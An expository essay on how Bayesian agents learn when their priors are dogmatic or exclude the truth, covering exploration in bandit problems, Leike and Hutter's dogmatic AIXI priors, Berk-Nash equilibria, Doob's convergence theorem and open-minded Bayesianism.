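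An agent with a dogmatic prior can be much more confident about which hypothesis is closer to the truth than an agent who considers every possibility. Suppose the first agent considers only two biases for a coin, 0.4 and 0.6, starts with even odds, and sees 510 heads in 1,000 flips. Bayes' rule gives odds of about 3,300 to 1 in favour of 0.6. A second agent has a uniform prior over all biases. By symmetry, 0.6 is closer to the truth than 0.4 if the bias is above one half, and the second agent's odds that it is are only 2.8 to 1. The first agent would agree with the second if it used a learning rate of about 0.13. But after 5,032 heads in 10,000 flips, the second agent's odds would again be 2.8 to 1, and the first agent would need a learning rate of about 0.04 to match them.

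Bissiri and colleagues' framework suggests another answer, in which the posterior is the best compromise between fitting the data and staying near the prior. Jewson says this posterior remains valid when the model is false, provided one agrees that the sum of the two terms is the right way to judge beliefs, which is a large proviso. Two agents with the same prior and data will have different probabilities if they care about different losses, whereas a standard Bayesian uses one posterior for every decision. And unless somebody has calibrated w, a posterior probability of 0.99 need not correspond to any particular strength of evidence.

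The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Cosma Shalizi put more weight on checking models than on the probabilities inside them. In their view, an agent can use its posterior as a working tool, compare its predictions with the data, and change the model when they disagree. Grünwald and van Ommen agree that checking is essential but consider this account incomplete. A spam filter or a model that predicts each word from the previous three is plainly false, but it may contain a hypothesis good enough for its task. Its users can then keep the model, provided they have a method that will find that hypothesis.

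Grünwald and van Ommen would prefer agents to say which questions their beliefs are adequate for. In the ranking example, A has the probability of outcome 3 exactly right, so it is a safe guide to how often that outcome occurs, but not to which of the other two is more likely. But the agent can't learn from its posterior which questions A is safe for, because the posterior gives A nearly all the probability whatever the question.

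## What if the agent's own actions decide what evidence it sees?

In the examples so far, the data would have been the same whatever the agent believed. But an agent that acts on its beliefs usually sees only the results of the option it chose. Suppose it takes action a in a share s(a) of periods, and let Dₐ(h) be the KL divergence of hypothesis h from the true distribution of results after that action. The log-odds on hypothesis g against h then change by an average of

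Σ s(a) × [Dₐ(h) − Dₐ(g)]

per period, where the sum runs over actions. An action that the agent never takes has a share of zero. However badly h describes the results of that action, the error never counts against it.

### A safe option and a risky one

Suppose an agent chooses repeatedly between two options. The safe one pays 1 with a known probability of 0.5. The risky one actually pays 1 with probability 0.7, but the agent gives this hypothesis a probability of 0.01 and gives the other 0.99 to the hypothesis that the risky option pays 1 with probability 0.2. It therefore expects the risky option to pay 0.99 × 0.2 + 0.01 × 0.7 = 0.205 on average, and if it cares only about the next payoff, it chooses the safe one. The safe option has the same chance of paying under both hypotheses, so the result leaves the odds against the truth at 99 to 1. The agent's beliefs therefore stay the same after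 every choice, and it never tries the risky option.

This prior would be easy to overcome if someone forced the agent to try the risky option. Each success would multiply the odds on 0.7 by 3.5 and each failure would multiply them by 0.375, raising the log odds by an average of 0.583 nats per trial. The agent prefers the risky option once it gives 0.7 a probability above 0.6, which means odds of 1.5 to 1. Reaching those odds takes ln 99 + ln 1.5 = 5.0 nats, or about nine trials on average. Results would vary by chance, with 46 per cent of such agents preferring the risky option after nine trials and 89 per cent after 20.

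An agent that plans ahead also considers what it might learn. It expects the first trial of the risky option to reduce its immediate reward by 0.295. Even if that trial revealed the truth, the expected gain would be only 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.002 for each later choice, so the trial can't be worthwhile unless at least 148 more choices follow. If enough choices remain, the agent will try the risky option.

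Short-sighted agents can stop too early even when they start with a good prior. An agent that gives the true hypothesis a probability of 0.7 begins with the risky option. If the first trial fails, that probability drops to 0.47 and the agent switches to the safe option for good. About 39 per cent of such agents eventually abandon the risky option, even though it is better.

### An agent that is afraid to deviate

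Planning ahead helps much less if the agent thinks a trial could do permanent harm. Leike and Hutter's *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) shows this for AIXI, an idealised agent that Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI receives observations and rewards between 0 and 1 from an unknown environment. Its prior gives positive probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate, and Leike and Hutter call such a prior universal. AIXI updates by Bayes' rule and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward, giving later rewards less weight. No computer can run it exactly, but some researchers have treated it as a standard for what an intelligent agent should do.

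If the real environment is computable, AIXI's prior contains a grain of truth. But Leike and Hutter prove that for any computable policy, even a bad one, some universal prior makes AIXI follow that policy as long as it expects more than a tiny reward from doing so. They call this prior dogmatic, even though it gives every computable environment positive probability.

The construction of the prior starts with a policy π, a small number ε, and the predictive distribution M of an ordinary universal prior. It then defines an environment H, for hell, that behaves exactly like M while the agent follows π. If the agent ever departs from π, H gives it zero reward forever. The dogmatic prior mixes H and M in the ratio 1 to ε. M is an average over all computable environments, so each of them still has positive probability.

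While the agent follows π, H and M give the same probability to everything it sees. Every likelihood ratio between them is one, so the posterior probability of H stays at its starting value,

1/(1 + ε).

With ε at 0.01, the agent is always 99 per cent sure that deviating leads to hell.

Now compare its options. Let V be the average future reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, that M predicts if the agent keeps following π. H predicts the same, so the agent expects V from obeying. If it deviates, it expects nothing under H and at most 1 under M, which gives an overall expectation of at most

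ε/(1 + ε),

and this is less than ε. The agent therefore follows π whenever V is above ε.

V can change, because the agent keeps learning about the rewards that π brings. If those rewards turn out to be close enough to zero, V may fall below ε, and the agent then has little to lose by deviating. But the agent can follow a mediocre policy forever. Leike and Hutter describe an agent that earns a reward of 1 for each digit it predicts correctly in a sequence of zeros and ones. If π gets every third digit right, it earns an average of 1/3, and a dogmatic AIXI will stick to it even though random guessing would earn 1/2. If the agent looked only one step ahead, it would predict well, because the threat of a bad future would not affect its choice.

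The problem can't be detected from the agent's forecasts, because while the agent follows π, it forecasts exactly as well as an agent with the ordinary prior. If someone forced it off π, its total extra log loss would be at most ln 101, or about 4.6 nats, by the earlier bound. AIXI learns to predict the rewards of its own policy, but it may never learn what other policies would have earned.

Leike and Hutter also describe an indifference prior, for an AIXI agent that counts rewards over only a fixed number of steps. The prior comes from a programming language in which every program starts with a string that scrambles the agent's actions. All the strings are equally likely, so the agent expects the same results whatever it does, and every policy looks optimal to it.

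Leike and Hutter agree that these priors are unnatural, but they point out that nobody has a satisfactory definition of a natural one. A universal prior depends on the programming language used to measure the length of each program. We could require that short programs translate between the chosen language and some reference language in both directions. But with ε at 0.01, translating from the ordinary language into the dogmatic one takes only about seven bits, and the translation back is also short if π is as simple as "do nothing". We would also still have to choose the reference language.

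### Making the agent explore

The obvious remedy is to make the agent explore more than its expected reward justifies. Leike and Hutter discuss Tor Lattimore's agent BayesExp, which does this. In every computable environment, its average shortfall from the best achievable reward goes to zero, whatever universal prior it starts with. But it has to take actions that it believes are very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

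The guarantee is also limited because it compares the agent only with the best it could do from its current position, so an agent in an inescapable trap can meet it perfectly. Exploration is much safer when every mistake is reversible. In an environment with a finite number of states, where the agent can always return to earlier ones, an ordinary Bayesian agent eventually acts almost optimally if it becomes patient enough over time.

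A Thompson sampling agent explores by drawing one hypothesis at random from its posterior and acting for a while as if it were true. With the two options above, it would try the risky one about once in 100 choices at first, and more often as the evidence came in. In *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, Leike (2016) proves that the policy's value converges to the optimal value when the truth belongs to a known countable class. If the agent can also recover from its mistakes, its total loss grows more slowly than the number of steps. Leike also applies the method to several agents with a grain of truth about one another.

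Another remedy is optimism, which means acting as if the most favourable hypothesis the agent hasn't yet ruled out were true. An optimistic agent would try the risky option immediately, but it can lose a lot of reward if the favourable hypothesis is false. If the risky option really gave a reward with probability 0.2, and the agent dropped a hypothesis once the data favoured a rival by 100 to 1, it would typically need about nine trials to drop the favourable hypothesis, losing an average of 0.3 on each.

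Designers could instead impose a learning phase, in which they choose the agent's actions for it. If they make a dogmatic AIXI depart from π and it then receives any positive reward, that reward immediately refutes H. But a learning phase of 1,000 steps would not change the probability of a slightly different hell, one that behaves like M for the first 1,000 steps, whatever the agent does, and punishes departures from π only after that. Forcing the agent to try an action can also be disastrous if the danger is real. How much an agent should explore depends on how likely the dangers are, so no rule that ignores the prior will suit every environment.

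### When the closest hypothesis depends on what the agent does

More exploration may not help an agent whose prior excludes the truth. For such an agent, the hypothesis that fits best can change with its actions, which in turn depend on the hypothesis it believes. Esponda and Pouzo (2014), in *Berk-Nash Equilibrium*, define the points at which the two are in balance. For a single agent, a Berk-Nash equilibrium is a set of long-run shares s(a) for its actions, together with a belief, that meet two conditions:

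- every action with a positive share is optimal given the belief
- the belief gives positive probability only to hypotheses that minimise Σ s(a) × Dₐ(h).

The first condition is the same as in a Nash equilibrium. The second replaces correct beliefs with the best-fitting ones, as in Berk's theorem. Esponda and Pouzo prove that if the agent's behaviour converges, it converges to an equilibrium of this kind. They also prove that at least one such equilibrium exists under their conditions, though behaviour may not converge to it.

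Always choosing the safe option is a Berk-Nash equilibrium in the example above. Both hypotheses fit the safe option's results perfectly, so the second condition allows the agent to keep believing that the risky option is bad. Always choosing the risky option is another equilibrium, in which the agent knows the truth. Economists call an equilibrium self-confirming if the agent's beliefs match everything it observes, as they do in both cases. Where many explanations fit equally well, *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives* narrows the second condition to the ones its selection theorem favours.

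### A price that never settles

Nyarko (1991), in *Learning in mis-specified models and the possibility of cycles*, showed that a misspecified agent may keep changing its actions forever. His example is a monopolist who doesn't know the demand for a product. Esponda and Pouzo (2026), in *Learning and Equilibrium under Model Misspecification*, give a numerical version. The seller can charge 2 or 10, and true average sales are 34 at the low price and 2 at the high one, so average revenue is 68 at the low price and 20 at the high one.

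The seller believes that average sales are A − B × price, with A between 33 and 40 and B between 3 and 3.5. The true values are 42 and 4, which the prior excludes. If the seller keeps charging 2, sales average 34, and the only allowed hypothesis that predicts this is A = 40 and B = 3. That hypothesis also predicts sales of 10 at the high price of 10, which would bring in 100 instead of 68, so the seller raises the price.

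If the seller always charges 10, only the hypotheses that predict sales of 2 at that price fit the data. They all predict sales of between 26.8 and 30 at a price of 2, for revenue of at least 53.6. This is more than the 20 the seller earns by charging 10, so the seller goes back to charging 2. Neither price can last, because the data from each make the other look more profitable.

The seller's beliefs keep swinging because of its own actions, whereas chance caused the swings for the agent who compared biases of 1/4 and 3/4 for a fair coin. In the only Berk-Nash equilibrium, the seller charges 10 in one period out of 36. The best-fitting hypothesis is then A = 40 and B = 10/3, which predicts revenue of 66.7 at either price. The seller can charge only one price in each period, so it keeps switching between the two. If the share of periods at a price of 10 settles down, it must settle at 1/36.

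The seller's mistake comes from how often it tries each price, not from a lack of exploration, since it has tried both many times. If it learned only from an experiment with equal numbers of periods at each price, the best fit would be A = 39 and B = 3.5. This predicts revenue of 64 at the low price and 40 at the high one, so the seller would correctly charge 2 from then on. But it also learns from ordinary sales, mostly at the low price, so its hypothesis ends up more accurate at that price and much too optimistic about the high one.

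### Overconfidence

Even when actions do settle, learning can make them worse. Esponda and Pouzo consider a worker whose average output is

(ability + effort) × return.

The agent is certain of her ability but overestimates it, and she learns about the return from her output. Suppose her true ability and the true return are both 1, but she believes her ability is 2. If effort a reduces her payoff by a²/2, the effort that seems best to her equals her estimate of the return. The true return is 1, so the optimal effort is 1.

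At an effort of 1, her average output is 2. She expected 3, and since she can't doubt her ability, she concludes that the return is only 2/3. She therefore reduces her effort to 2/3, but this lowers her output again, and the return that best explains it is now 0.625. In general, the best-fitting return at effort a is (1 + a)/(2 + a). Her effort and her estimate keep falling until both reach 0.618. (A worker who uses all her past data, instead of only the latest, gets there more slowly.)

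Lower effort makes her estimate worse because her ability then accounts for more of her output, so her mistake about her ability affects the estimate more. Paul Heidhues, Botond Kőszegi and Philipp Strack described this kind of spiral in 2018, and *Dynamic Decision-Making under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls it "misdirected learning". Heidhues, Kőszegi and Strack (2021) show that beliefs and actions converge in a class of problems where both can vary continuously and a single number summarises the agent's beliefs. The seller's problem is outside this class because there are only two prices to choose from.

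An underconfident worker's mistake partly corrects itself. If she believes her ability is 0.5 and exerts an effort of 1, she estimates the return at 1.33. She then works harder, which makes her ability less important, and her estimate settles at about 1.28.

In equilibrium, the overconfident worker expects to produce (2 + 0.618) × 0.618 = 1.618 on average, and she actually produces (1 + 0.618) × 1 = 1.618. Because the two match, her output gives her no reason to suspect that she is wrong about her ability, although an effort of 1 would make her better off.

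### Tiny errors when learning is slow

The worker's mistake was large. If she had believed her ability was 1.01, her effort would have settled at about 0.995, close to the best choice. *Belief Convergence under Misspecified Learning* (Frick, Iijima and Ishii, 2021) shows that much smaller errors can ruin learning when actions become less informative as agents grow more confident.

In one of their examples, people decide one after another whether to use a new product. Each has some private information about its safety and also sees what earlier people chose. If they understood one another perfectly, they would learn how safe the product is. But if they slightly underestimate how willing others are to take risks, in the long run they become confident that the product has the highest possible level of safety, however unsafe it really is.

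Some invented figures show why. Suppose the product is unsafe. Early on, people expect 60 per cent of others to choose it if it is safe and 50 per cent if it is not. The real figure is 51 per cent, because others are a little bolder than people think. This is much closer to 50 than to 60, so the evidence favours the truth. As people become confident that the product is unsafe, they rely more on what earlier people did and less on their private information. Their choices then depend less on how safe the product really is, and the two forecasts move closer together, say to 50.5 and 50 per cent. If the real figure is still 51 per cent, it is now closer to the forecast for a safe product, so people take the slightly higher number of purchases as evidence that the product is safe.

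If people become confident that the product is safe, the same error keeps them confident. The two forecasts are again close together, and the real figure is above both.

KL divergence can't settle such cases if we apply it only when agents are certain. Their choices then no longer depend on private information, so all levels of safety can give the same forecast and fit equally well. Frick and her co-authors instead look at beliefs near certainty. They compare hypotheses by averaging a power of the odds between them, much as the proof about misspecified priors used the fifth root.

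A single person can fail in the same way. Suppose someone pays a little for feedback on their ability and interprets it slightly too favorably. As they become more confident, they buy feedback that is less precise, and in the long run they greatly overestimate their ability.

As Frick and colleagues note, however, Aislinn Bohren and Daniel Hauser proved that agents with slightly misspecified models still learn the truth when their learning does not slow down like this. Even when learning does fail, the failure may take a long time to appear. In the invented figures, an error of a hundredth of a point would begin to mislead people only after their forecasts were within about two hundredths of a point of each other.

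### Which mistakes survive competition?

*Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (Ba, 2021) studies an agent that, unlike those so far, considers a rival model, meaning a different set of hypotheses with its own prior. The agent acts on one model at a time and switches when the data become more probable under the rival by some factor greater than one. A model persists against a rival if there is a positive probability that the agent eventually settles on it permanently.

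An agent can keep some wrong models forever, no matter which rival models it compares them with, including the true one. Suppose an agent is certain that the risky option pays with probability 0.2, and will switch to a rival model only if it predicts the data ten times better. In the rival model the probability is 0.7, which is correct. But the agent always chooses the safe option, for which both models make the same forecast, so the rival never predicts better and the agent never switches.

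Now suppose the risky option pays with probability 0.4, but an optimistic agent is certain the probability is 0.7. This agent keeps choosing the risky option and sees how often it fails. After about 12 trials, the results will typically be ten times as likely under a rival model with the correct probability as under the agent's model. Ba uses the same reasoning to argue that extreme pessimism about the stock market should last longer than extreme optimism, because pessimists stay out of the market while optimists invest and learn from their losses.

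Ba's main theorem is that a model can persist against every rival if and only if it has a self-confirming equilibrium that an agent using only that model would, with positive probability, reach and never leave. The overconfident worker's forecasts are perfect in equilibrium, so a rival model with her true ability could not beat them there. The seller, however, holds an equilibrium belief that predicts average sales of 6.7 at the high price, when the true average is 2. If random variation in sales has a standard deviation of 1, a single period at that price would usually be enough for the true model to do ten times better.

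The agent's prior must also be concentrated near the equilibrium belief. Ba shows that if it is more spread out, some rival is certain to displace the model. In a later version of the paper, *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, Ba adds that a simple wrong model with an entrenched prior can be more robust than a complex correct one. This makes sense if the complex model must spread its prior over many hypotheses and so forecasts badly at first.

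Considering more rivals doesn't always help, because one of them may fit the data by luck. With 50 false rivals and a threshold of 10, the earlier bound on misleading evidence doesn't usefully limit the probability that one of them displaces the exact truth. With a threshold of 1,000, that probability is at most 5 per cent. Ba similarly finds that the true model may fail to persist against an unlimited number of rivals, and that a high enough threshold solves the problem when the number is limited.

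Fudenberg and Lanzani (2023), in *Which misspecifications persist?*, instead judge models by how much their users earn. In their account, each generation learns from the actions and results of the previous one. A few people adopt a wider set of hypotheses, and their share of the population grows if they earn more than the others. Self-confirming equilibria survive all such changes, because no wider set of hypotheses can explain the data better.

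Other equilibria can survive because a model that fits better may lead to worse actions. Suppose most sellers believe that B is exactly 3.5 and that A is at most 39. They predict sales of 32 at the low price, 2 too few, but they correctly charge 2. A few sellers then adopt the wider ranges from the previous example. They can now explain sales of 34 perfectly, with A = 40 and B = 3, so they raise their price to 10. Their revenue falls from 68 to 20, and the wider model dies out even though it was closer to the truth.

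Fudenberg and Lanzani find that an equilibrium survives small additions to the set of hypotheses if the equilibrium action is the only best choice under every best-fitting hypothesis. It may still fail when people drop a whole assumption, such as that two quantities are independent. A new model can also undermine an old one even if its users earn no more, because they try different actions and everyone else learns from the results.

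When people interact, a false belief can be an advantage. *Which misspecifications persist?* cites work by Kevin He and Jonathan Libgober in which some mistaken models do better than correct ones when payoffs depend on what others do, a setting developed in *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025). For example, a seller who wrongly believes that a price war would be cheap may scare off competitors who would not have believed a better-informed seller's threat to start one.

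An agent that worries that its model is misspecified may not settle down either. According to *Singular Equilibrium and Selection of Narratives*, Lanzani showed in 2025 that this worry can cause endless cycles when it rises and falls with how well the model fits. Fudenberg and Mudekereza found in 2026 that penalising complex alternatives can stop these cycles.

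## Can an agent notice and repair a prior that leaves out the truth?

A Bayesian agent learns little about whether its model is wrong by examining its own beliefs, because it is certain that enough evidence will lead it to the truth, even if its prior has ruled the truth out.

This certainty follows from a theorem that Joseph Doob published in 1953. Gong, Kadane and colleagues (2020), in *Deceptive Credences*, apply it to an agent that watches an endless sequence of coin flips. Let H be any claim whose truth the whole sequence would settle, such as "the proportion of heads tends to 0.6", and let Pₙ(H) be the agent's probability for H after n flips. Then

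P( Pₙ(H) tends to 1 if H is true and to 0 if H is false ) = 1,

where P is the agent's own prior.

To see why, imagine a ticket that pays 1 if H is true. The agent considers Pₙ(H) a fair price for the ticket after n flips, so it expects no one to profit on average by trading at that price. Suppose a trader repeatedly buys one ticket when the price falls below 0.4 and sells it when the price rises above 0.6. Each completed trade earns at least 0.2, and the trader can lose at most 0.4, on a last ticket left unsold. The agent's expected number of completed trades is therefore at most two, however long the trader continues. The agent gives probability zero to endless swings between 0.4 and 0.6, or between any other two prices, so it is certain that the price will settle. The price settles at 0 or 1 because the whole sequence of flips determines whether H is true.

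Every probability in this argument comes from the agent's prior. An agent who is certain that a coin is fair is also certain that the proportion of heads will tend to one half, and stays certain even if the coin's bias is 0.6 and the proportion tends to 0.6 instead. Gong and colleagues call data deceptive if they make an agent certain of a falsehood. They show that if an agent thinks every finite run of flips is possible, deceptive data exist for every claim to which its prior gives probability one, unless the claim holds for all sequences. This applies even to the uniform prior over biases, which makes the agent certain that the proportion of heads will converge. If the data are one head, ten tails, 100 heads, 1,000 tails and so on, the proportion keeps swinging between about 0.91 and 0.09, but the agent remains certain that it will converge.

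### Is this certainty arrogant?

*Bayesian Orgulity* (Belot 2013) argues that Doob's theorem is an embarrassment for Bayesians. In its main example, an agent sees a sequence of zeros and ones, one digit at a time, and wants to know whether the whole sequence is the binary expansion of a rational number. No finite amount of data can settle this, because the sequence is such an expansion only if, from some point on, it repeats the same block forever.

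Belot calls a prior open-minded if, whatever the agent has seen, some further data would put the probability that the sequence repeats at one half or more, and other data would put it below one half. One such prior gives half its probability to a fair coin and divides the other half among all the repeating sequences, arranged in a list. The first sequence gets nine tenths of that half, the second gets nine hundredths, and so on.

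We can make this agent change its mind forever by alternating between two steps. In the first, we choose a repeating sequence that fits the data so far and show the agent that sequence's next digits. Each digit halves the likelihood of the fair coin but not that of the chosen sequence, so the agent comes to think that the data probably repeat. In the second, we show digits that contradict the most probable repeating sequence still possible. Each digit again halves the fair coin's likelihood, but it cuts the total weight of the repeating sequences at least ninefold, so the agent changes its mind.

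Such sequences are typical in a topological sense. If two players take turns adding blocks of digits to a sequence, the second can always add a block that makes the agent change its mind twice, whatever the first has written. The sequences on which the agent eventually settles therefore form a topologically negligible set, even though the agent gives that set probability one.

Belot objects that a Bayesian can't admit any chance of failing on these sequences. He doesn't blame Bayesians for the failure itself, since every other method fails on a similar set. But a person might reasonably choose a prior as the best available and still think it could fail. Changing the prior doesn't help, because each prior fails on infinitely many sequences and assigns them a total probability of zero.

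One could respond by forbidding open-minded priors. Belot replies with the example of Saturn's moon Hyperion, whose rotation may be chaotic. Suppose someone records every second which of two points on Hyperion's surface is closer to Saturn, and wants to know whether the record is periodic. It seems strange to require this person to believe that some finite stretch of data could settle the question for good.

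The first of Simon Huttegger's two replies that bear on dogmatic priors, in *Bayesian Convergence to the Truth and the Metaphysics of Possible Worlds*, is that topology is not a guide to rational belief. An example in Gong and colleagues' paper supports him. Sequences in which the proportion of heads forever swings all the way between 0 and 1 are also topologically typical, but hardly anyone would expect a coin to behave like that. This is a good answer to the argument from typical sequences, but it doesn't remove the worry about dogmatic priors, which can rule out something as ordinary as a coin with bias 0.6.

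Huttegger's second reply is that nobody observes an infinite sequence. If a prior gives every finite run a positive probability, any finite run could be the beginning of a sequence on which the agent succeeds or of one on which it fails. Huttegger therefore adopts Andrei Kolmogorov's idea of treating two events as the same if they differ only by a set with prior probability zero. The set of sequences on which the agent fails has prior probability zero, so it is treated as the empty set, and convergence has no exceptions.

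The finite-horizon reply lets the agent's own prior determine which differences are negligible. A prior that is certain the coin is fair meets both of Huttegger's conditions for the basic construction, since it gives every finite run positive probability and each individual infinite sequence probability zero. The construction then treats "the proportion of heads tends to 0.6" as impossible, even though a few hundred flips are usually enough to tell a coin with bias 0.6 from a fair one. So the reply may justify ignoring Belot's more exotic sequences, but it gives a dogmatic agent no reason to trust its prior.

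Adam Elga replies that Bayesians can be modest if they give up countable additivity, which Doob's theorem requires. Suppose an agent gives probability one half to the hypothesis that a coin is fair forever, and one half to the hypothesis that it is fair until some flip N and then always lands heads. The agent is certain that N is a whole number but gives each particular number probability zero. Any finite run of flips is then equally likely under both hypotheses, because the agent is certain that the change, if there is one, comes later. Its probabilities stay at one half forever, and it knows in advance that it will never learn which hypothesis is true.

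This shows that Bayesian coherence does not require confidence in convergence, but this modesty has a serious drawback. The agent's belief about N amounts to a fair lottery with infinitely many tickets, in which every ticket has probability zero but one is certain to win. *Beyond Finite Additivity* (2024) argues for a rule that would prohibit such lotteries, while leaving open whether to accept countable additivity in full.

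Gong and colleagues add that admitting a chance of failure may not change what the agent does. In Elga's example, the agent is sure from the start that it will become certain of a falsehood. Once it is certain, it acts exactly as it would if it were right, because its decisions depend only on its current probabilities. To be useful, modesty would have to change what the agent does when its model fails.

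### Checking the forecasts

Bayesians are just as sure of their own forecasting records. Belot cites a 1982 result of Philip Dawid's that implies an agent who gives a probability of snow each day is certain its forecasts will match the actual frequency of snow in the long run, both on days when it puts the probability at one half or more and on days when it puts it lower. The agent therefore expects to pass such tests and, given its prior, would put any failure down to bad luck, so a test can help only if someone is willing to act on a failure anyway.

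Whether an agent notices that its prior leaves out the truth depends on the check it uses. Comparing its average log loss with the loss it expected can miss the error. An agent that is certain a coin is fair expects to lose ln 2, or 0.693 nats, per flip, and loses exactly that whether the coin lands heads or tails. If the bias is 0.6, a forecaster that predicted 0.6 would lose only 0.673 on average, but the agent's own loss would still match its expectation. The agent that allowed biases of 0.5 and 0.8 has the same problem once it has settled on 0.5.

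Counting heads works much better. With a fair coin, the number of heads in n flips has a standard deviation of 0.5√n. A coin with bias 0.6 produces an average surplus of 0.1n heads, which reaches three standard deviations when

0.1n = 3 × 0.5√n, or n = 225.

About half of such coins will have failed the check by then, and about 95 per cent will fail it at 530 flips. A fair coin would deviate this far at flip 225 only about 0.3 per cent of the time.

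Someone who repeats this test after every flip will eventually reject even a fair coin. It is safer to compare the fair-coin hypothesis with the forecasts of an agent with a uniform prior, and reject it once the data are 1,000 times as probable under those forecasts. By the earlier bound on misleading evidence, the chance of ever rejecting a fair coin this way is at most 1 in 1,000, however long the test continues. Rejecting the hypothesis typically takes about 490 flips of a coin with bias 0.6, so protection against repeated checking roughly doubles the number of flips needed.

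No single check finds every error. A coin that alternates between heads and tails lands heads half the time, as expected of a fair coin, but its result changes 99 times in 100 flips, when a fair coin would average about 50. Checking forecasts can't reveal some other errors. The overconfident worker and the dogmatic AIXI agent accurately predict the results of their own actions, so they could discover their mistakes only by exploring.

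### When people keep a wrong model

People don't always notice a failed check, even with plenty of feedback. Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel (2024) studied this in *Mental Models and Learning*. Participants had to estimate the chance that a project had succeeded after seeing the result of a test. They knew that 15 per cent of projects succeed and that the test is right 80 per cent of the time. After a positive result, the correct answer is

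(0.15 × 0.8) / (0.15 × 0.8 + 0.85 × 0.2) = 0.41,

but many people ignore the 15 per cent and answer 80. The participants did the task for 200 rounds and received feedback on whether the projects had succeeded.

This was far more evidence than they needed. In 200 rounds there are about 58 positive results on average, and about 24 of them come from successful projects. Someone who believes the 80 per cent figure should expect about 46 successful projects among them. The gap between the expected and actual counts would typically reach three standard deviations after ten positive results.

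Even so, participants' answers were on average still far from correct at the end. Another group, who did not know the two percentages and had to rely on feedback, finished closer to the correct answer. Esponda, Vespa and Yuksel suggest that people with a wrong model are confident in their first answer and so pay little attention to the feedback. Unlike Bayesians who give the truth probability zero, these participants could have changed their minds at any time. But an agent that is confident in its model has little reason to check it, so it may help to schedule checks in advance.

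### Reserving probability for the unknown

A failed check shows that something is wrong but not what to believe instead. Too many heads might mean that the coin is biased, or that each flip depends on the last. In 1970 Abner Shimony suggested that scientists divide most of their probability among the seriously proposed hypotheses and keep some for a "catch-all", the hypothesis that none of these is true.

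The catch-all keeps the agent from being certain that its list is complete, but the agent can't use Bayes' rule to update the catch-all's probability in the usual way. That would require the probability of the data if "something else" is true, and a hypothesis with no content doesn't provide one. Sylvia Wenmackers and Jan-Willem Romeijn developed Shimony's idea into several versions of an approach they call open-minded Bayesianism. In one version, the agent normally works with probabilities conditional on the truth being on its list. When it adds a new hypothesis, it takes that hypothesis's prior from the catch-all's probability.

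Suppose a coin's true bias is 0.6, but an agent considers only biases of 0.5 and 0.8, giving each a prior of 0.45 and keeping 0.1 in reserve for other hypotheses. After 100 flips with 60 heads, it is almost certain of 0.5. Someone then suggests 0.6, and the agent gives it half the reserve, a prior of 0.05. The prior odds on 0.6 against 0.5 are 1 to 9, and the flips favour 0.6 by 7.5 to 1, so the agent immediately gives the bias it had left out a probability of about 45 per cent.

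### How new hypotheses can prevent learning

New hypotheses can also keep an agent from converging to the truth, even after it has found the true hypothesis. In *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism* (2021), Tom Sterkenburg and Rianne de Heide show that none of Wenmackers and Romeijn's versions guarantees convergence if false hypotheses keep arriving. If only finitely many arrive, the agent still converges, because it eventually becomes an ordinary Bayesian with the truth on its list.

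The danger is clearest when the agent has no fixed reserve and can give new hypotheses any probability. Suppose a coin lands heads 90 per cent of the time and the agent already has the right hypothesis. If the agent keeps adding hypotheses that predict tails with certainty, and gives each a probability of 20 per cent, its forecast for tails will repeatedly rise to at least 20 per cent when it should be 10 per cent.

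A limited reserve doesn't solve this, because people can tailor a new hypothesis to the data. Suppose a coin is fair, and the agent gives that hypothesis a prior of 0.9 and keeps 0.1 in reserve. After 20 flips, someone proposes that the coin was bound to produce the exact sequence observed, and that the next flip will land heads with probability 0.9. This hypothesis gives the data probability one, while the fair-coin hypothesis gives them a probability of about one in a million. Even if the new hypothesis gets a prior of only one in 10,000, it ends up about 117 times as probable as the fair-coin hypothesis, and the agent forecasts heads with a probability of nearly 0.9.

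Later flips will show that this hypothesis is wrong, but someone can then propose another. The agent can halve the prior it gives each new hypothesis so that the reserve never runs out, but the hypothesis then needs to fit only one more past flip to offset the halving. The agent's forecasts can therefore go wrong infinitely often even though the truth has a large prior.

This is consistent with the earlier bound on log loss, which limits how often an agent with a grain of truth can forecast badly, because that bound applies to an agent that makes all its forecasts from a single prior. Here, the agent gives each new hypothesis full credit for fitting the past data, even though that hypothesis played no part in the agent's earlier forecasts.

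Sterkenburg and de Heide's solution is to treat a new hypothesis as though it had made the same forecasts as the agent until someone proposed it. The old data then have no effect on its probability, so it starts with just the probability the agent takes from the reserve. If the truth is ever on the list, the agent's forecasts for the next observation converge to the true probabilities. This happens with probability one under the true distribution, whatever procedure produces the later hypotheses and their priors.

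The proof works because the agent now forecasts as if it had started with a prior over all the hypotheses, including those that nobody had yet proposed. If the true hypothesis receives a prior of 0.05, the agent's total log loss from then on exceeds that of the truth by at most ln 20, or 3.0 nats, no matter how many hypotheses are added later.

The drawback is that the agent learns more slowly from a good idea. In the example with 60 heads in 100 flips, the bias of 0.6 would start with a probability of about 5 per cent instead of 45, and would need about 144 more flips to reach even odds. Under this rule, geologists who added continental drift to their list would have had to ignore the matching coastlines and fossils they already knew. The rule seems too strict for a hypothesis formed without looking at the data, though it is sensible for one designed to fit them.

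The agent also gives up some coherence between its beliefs at different times. What it now thinks it should believe after seeing certain data can differ from what it will actually believe, because it may add new hypotheses in the meantime. The guarantee covers only predictions of the next observation. Sterkenburg and de Heide suspect that forecasts of the whole future also converge, but they don't prove it. Their method doesn't specify when the agent should look for new hypotheses, so it works best alongside checks like the ones above.

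### Choosing a prior by its consequences

It may be better to avoid a bad prior than to repair one. As in the raven example, Lin starts with how an agent's beliefs should respond to evidence and works out which priors would produce that response. Some of the usual rules about priors then follow from requiring that beliefs converge to the truth.

Many Bayesians would object that later beliefs need no separate rules, because the prior and Bayes' rule already determine them. Lin replies that coherence only restricts how probabilities fit together and does not require an agent to have a probability for every claim. A scientist may begin with only a few background assumptions. When the scientist later forms a view about a hypothesis, they can reasonably consider where each possible prior would lead.

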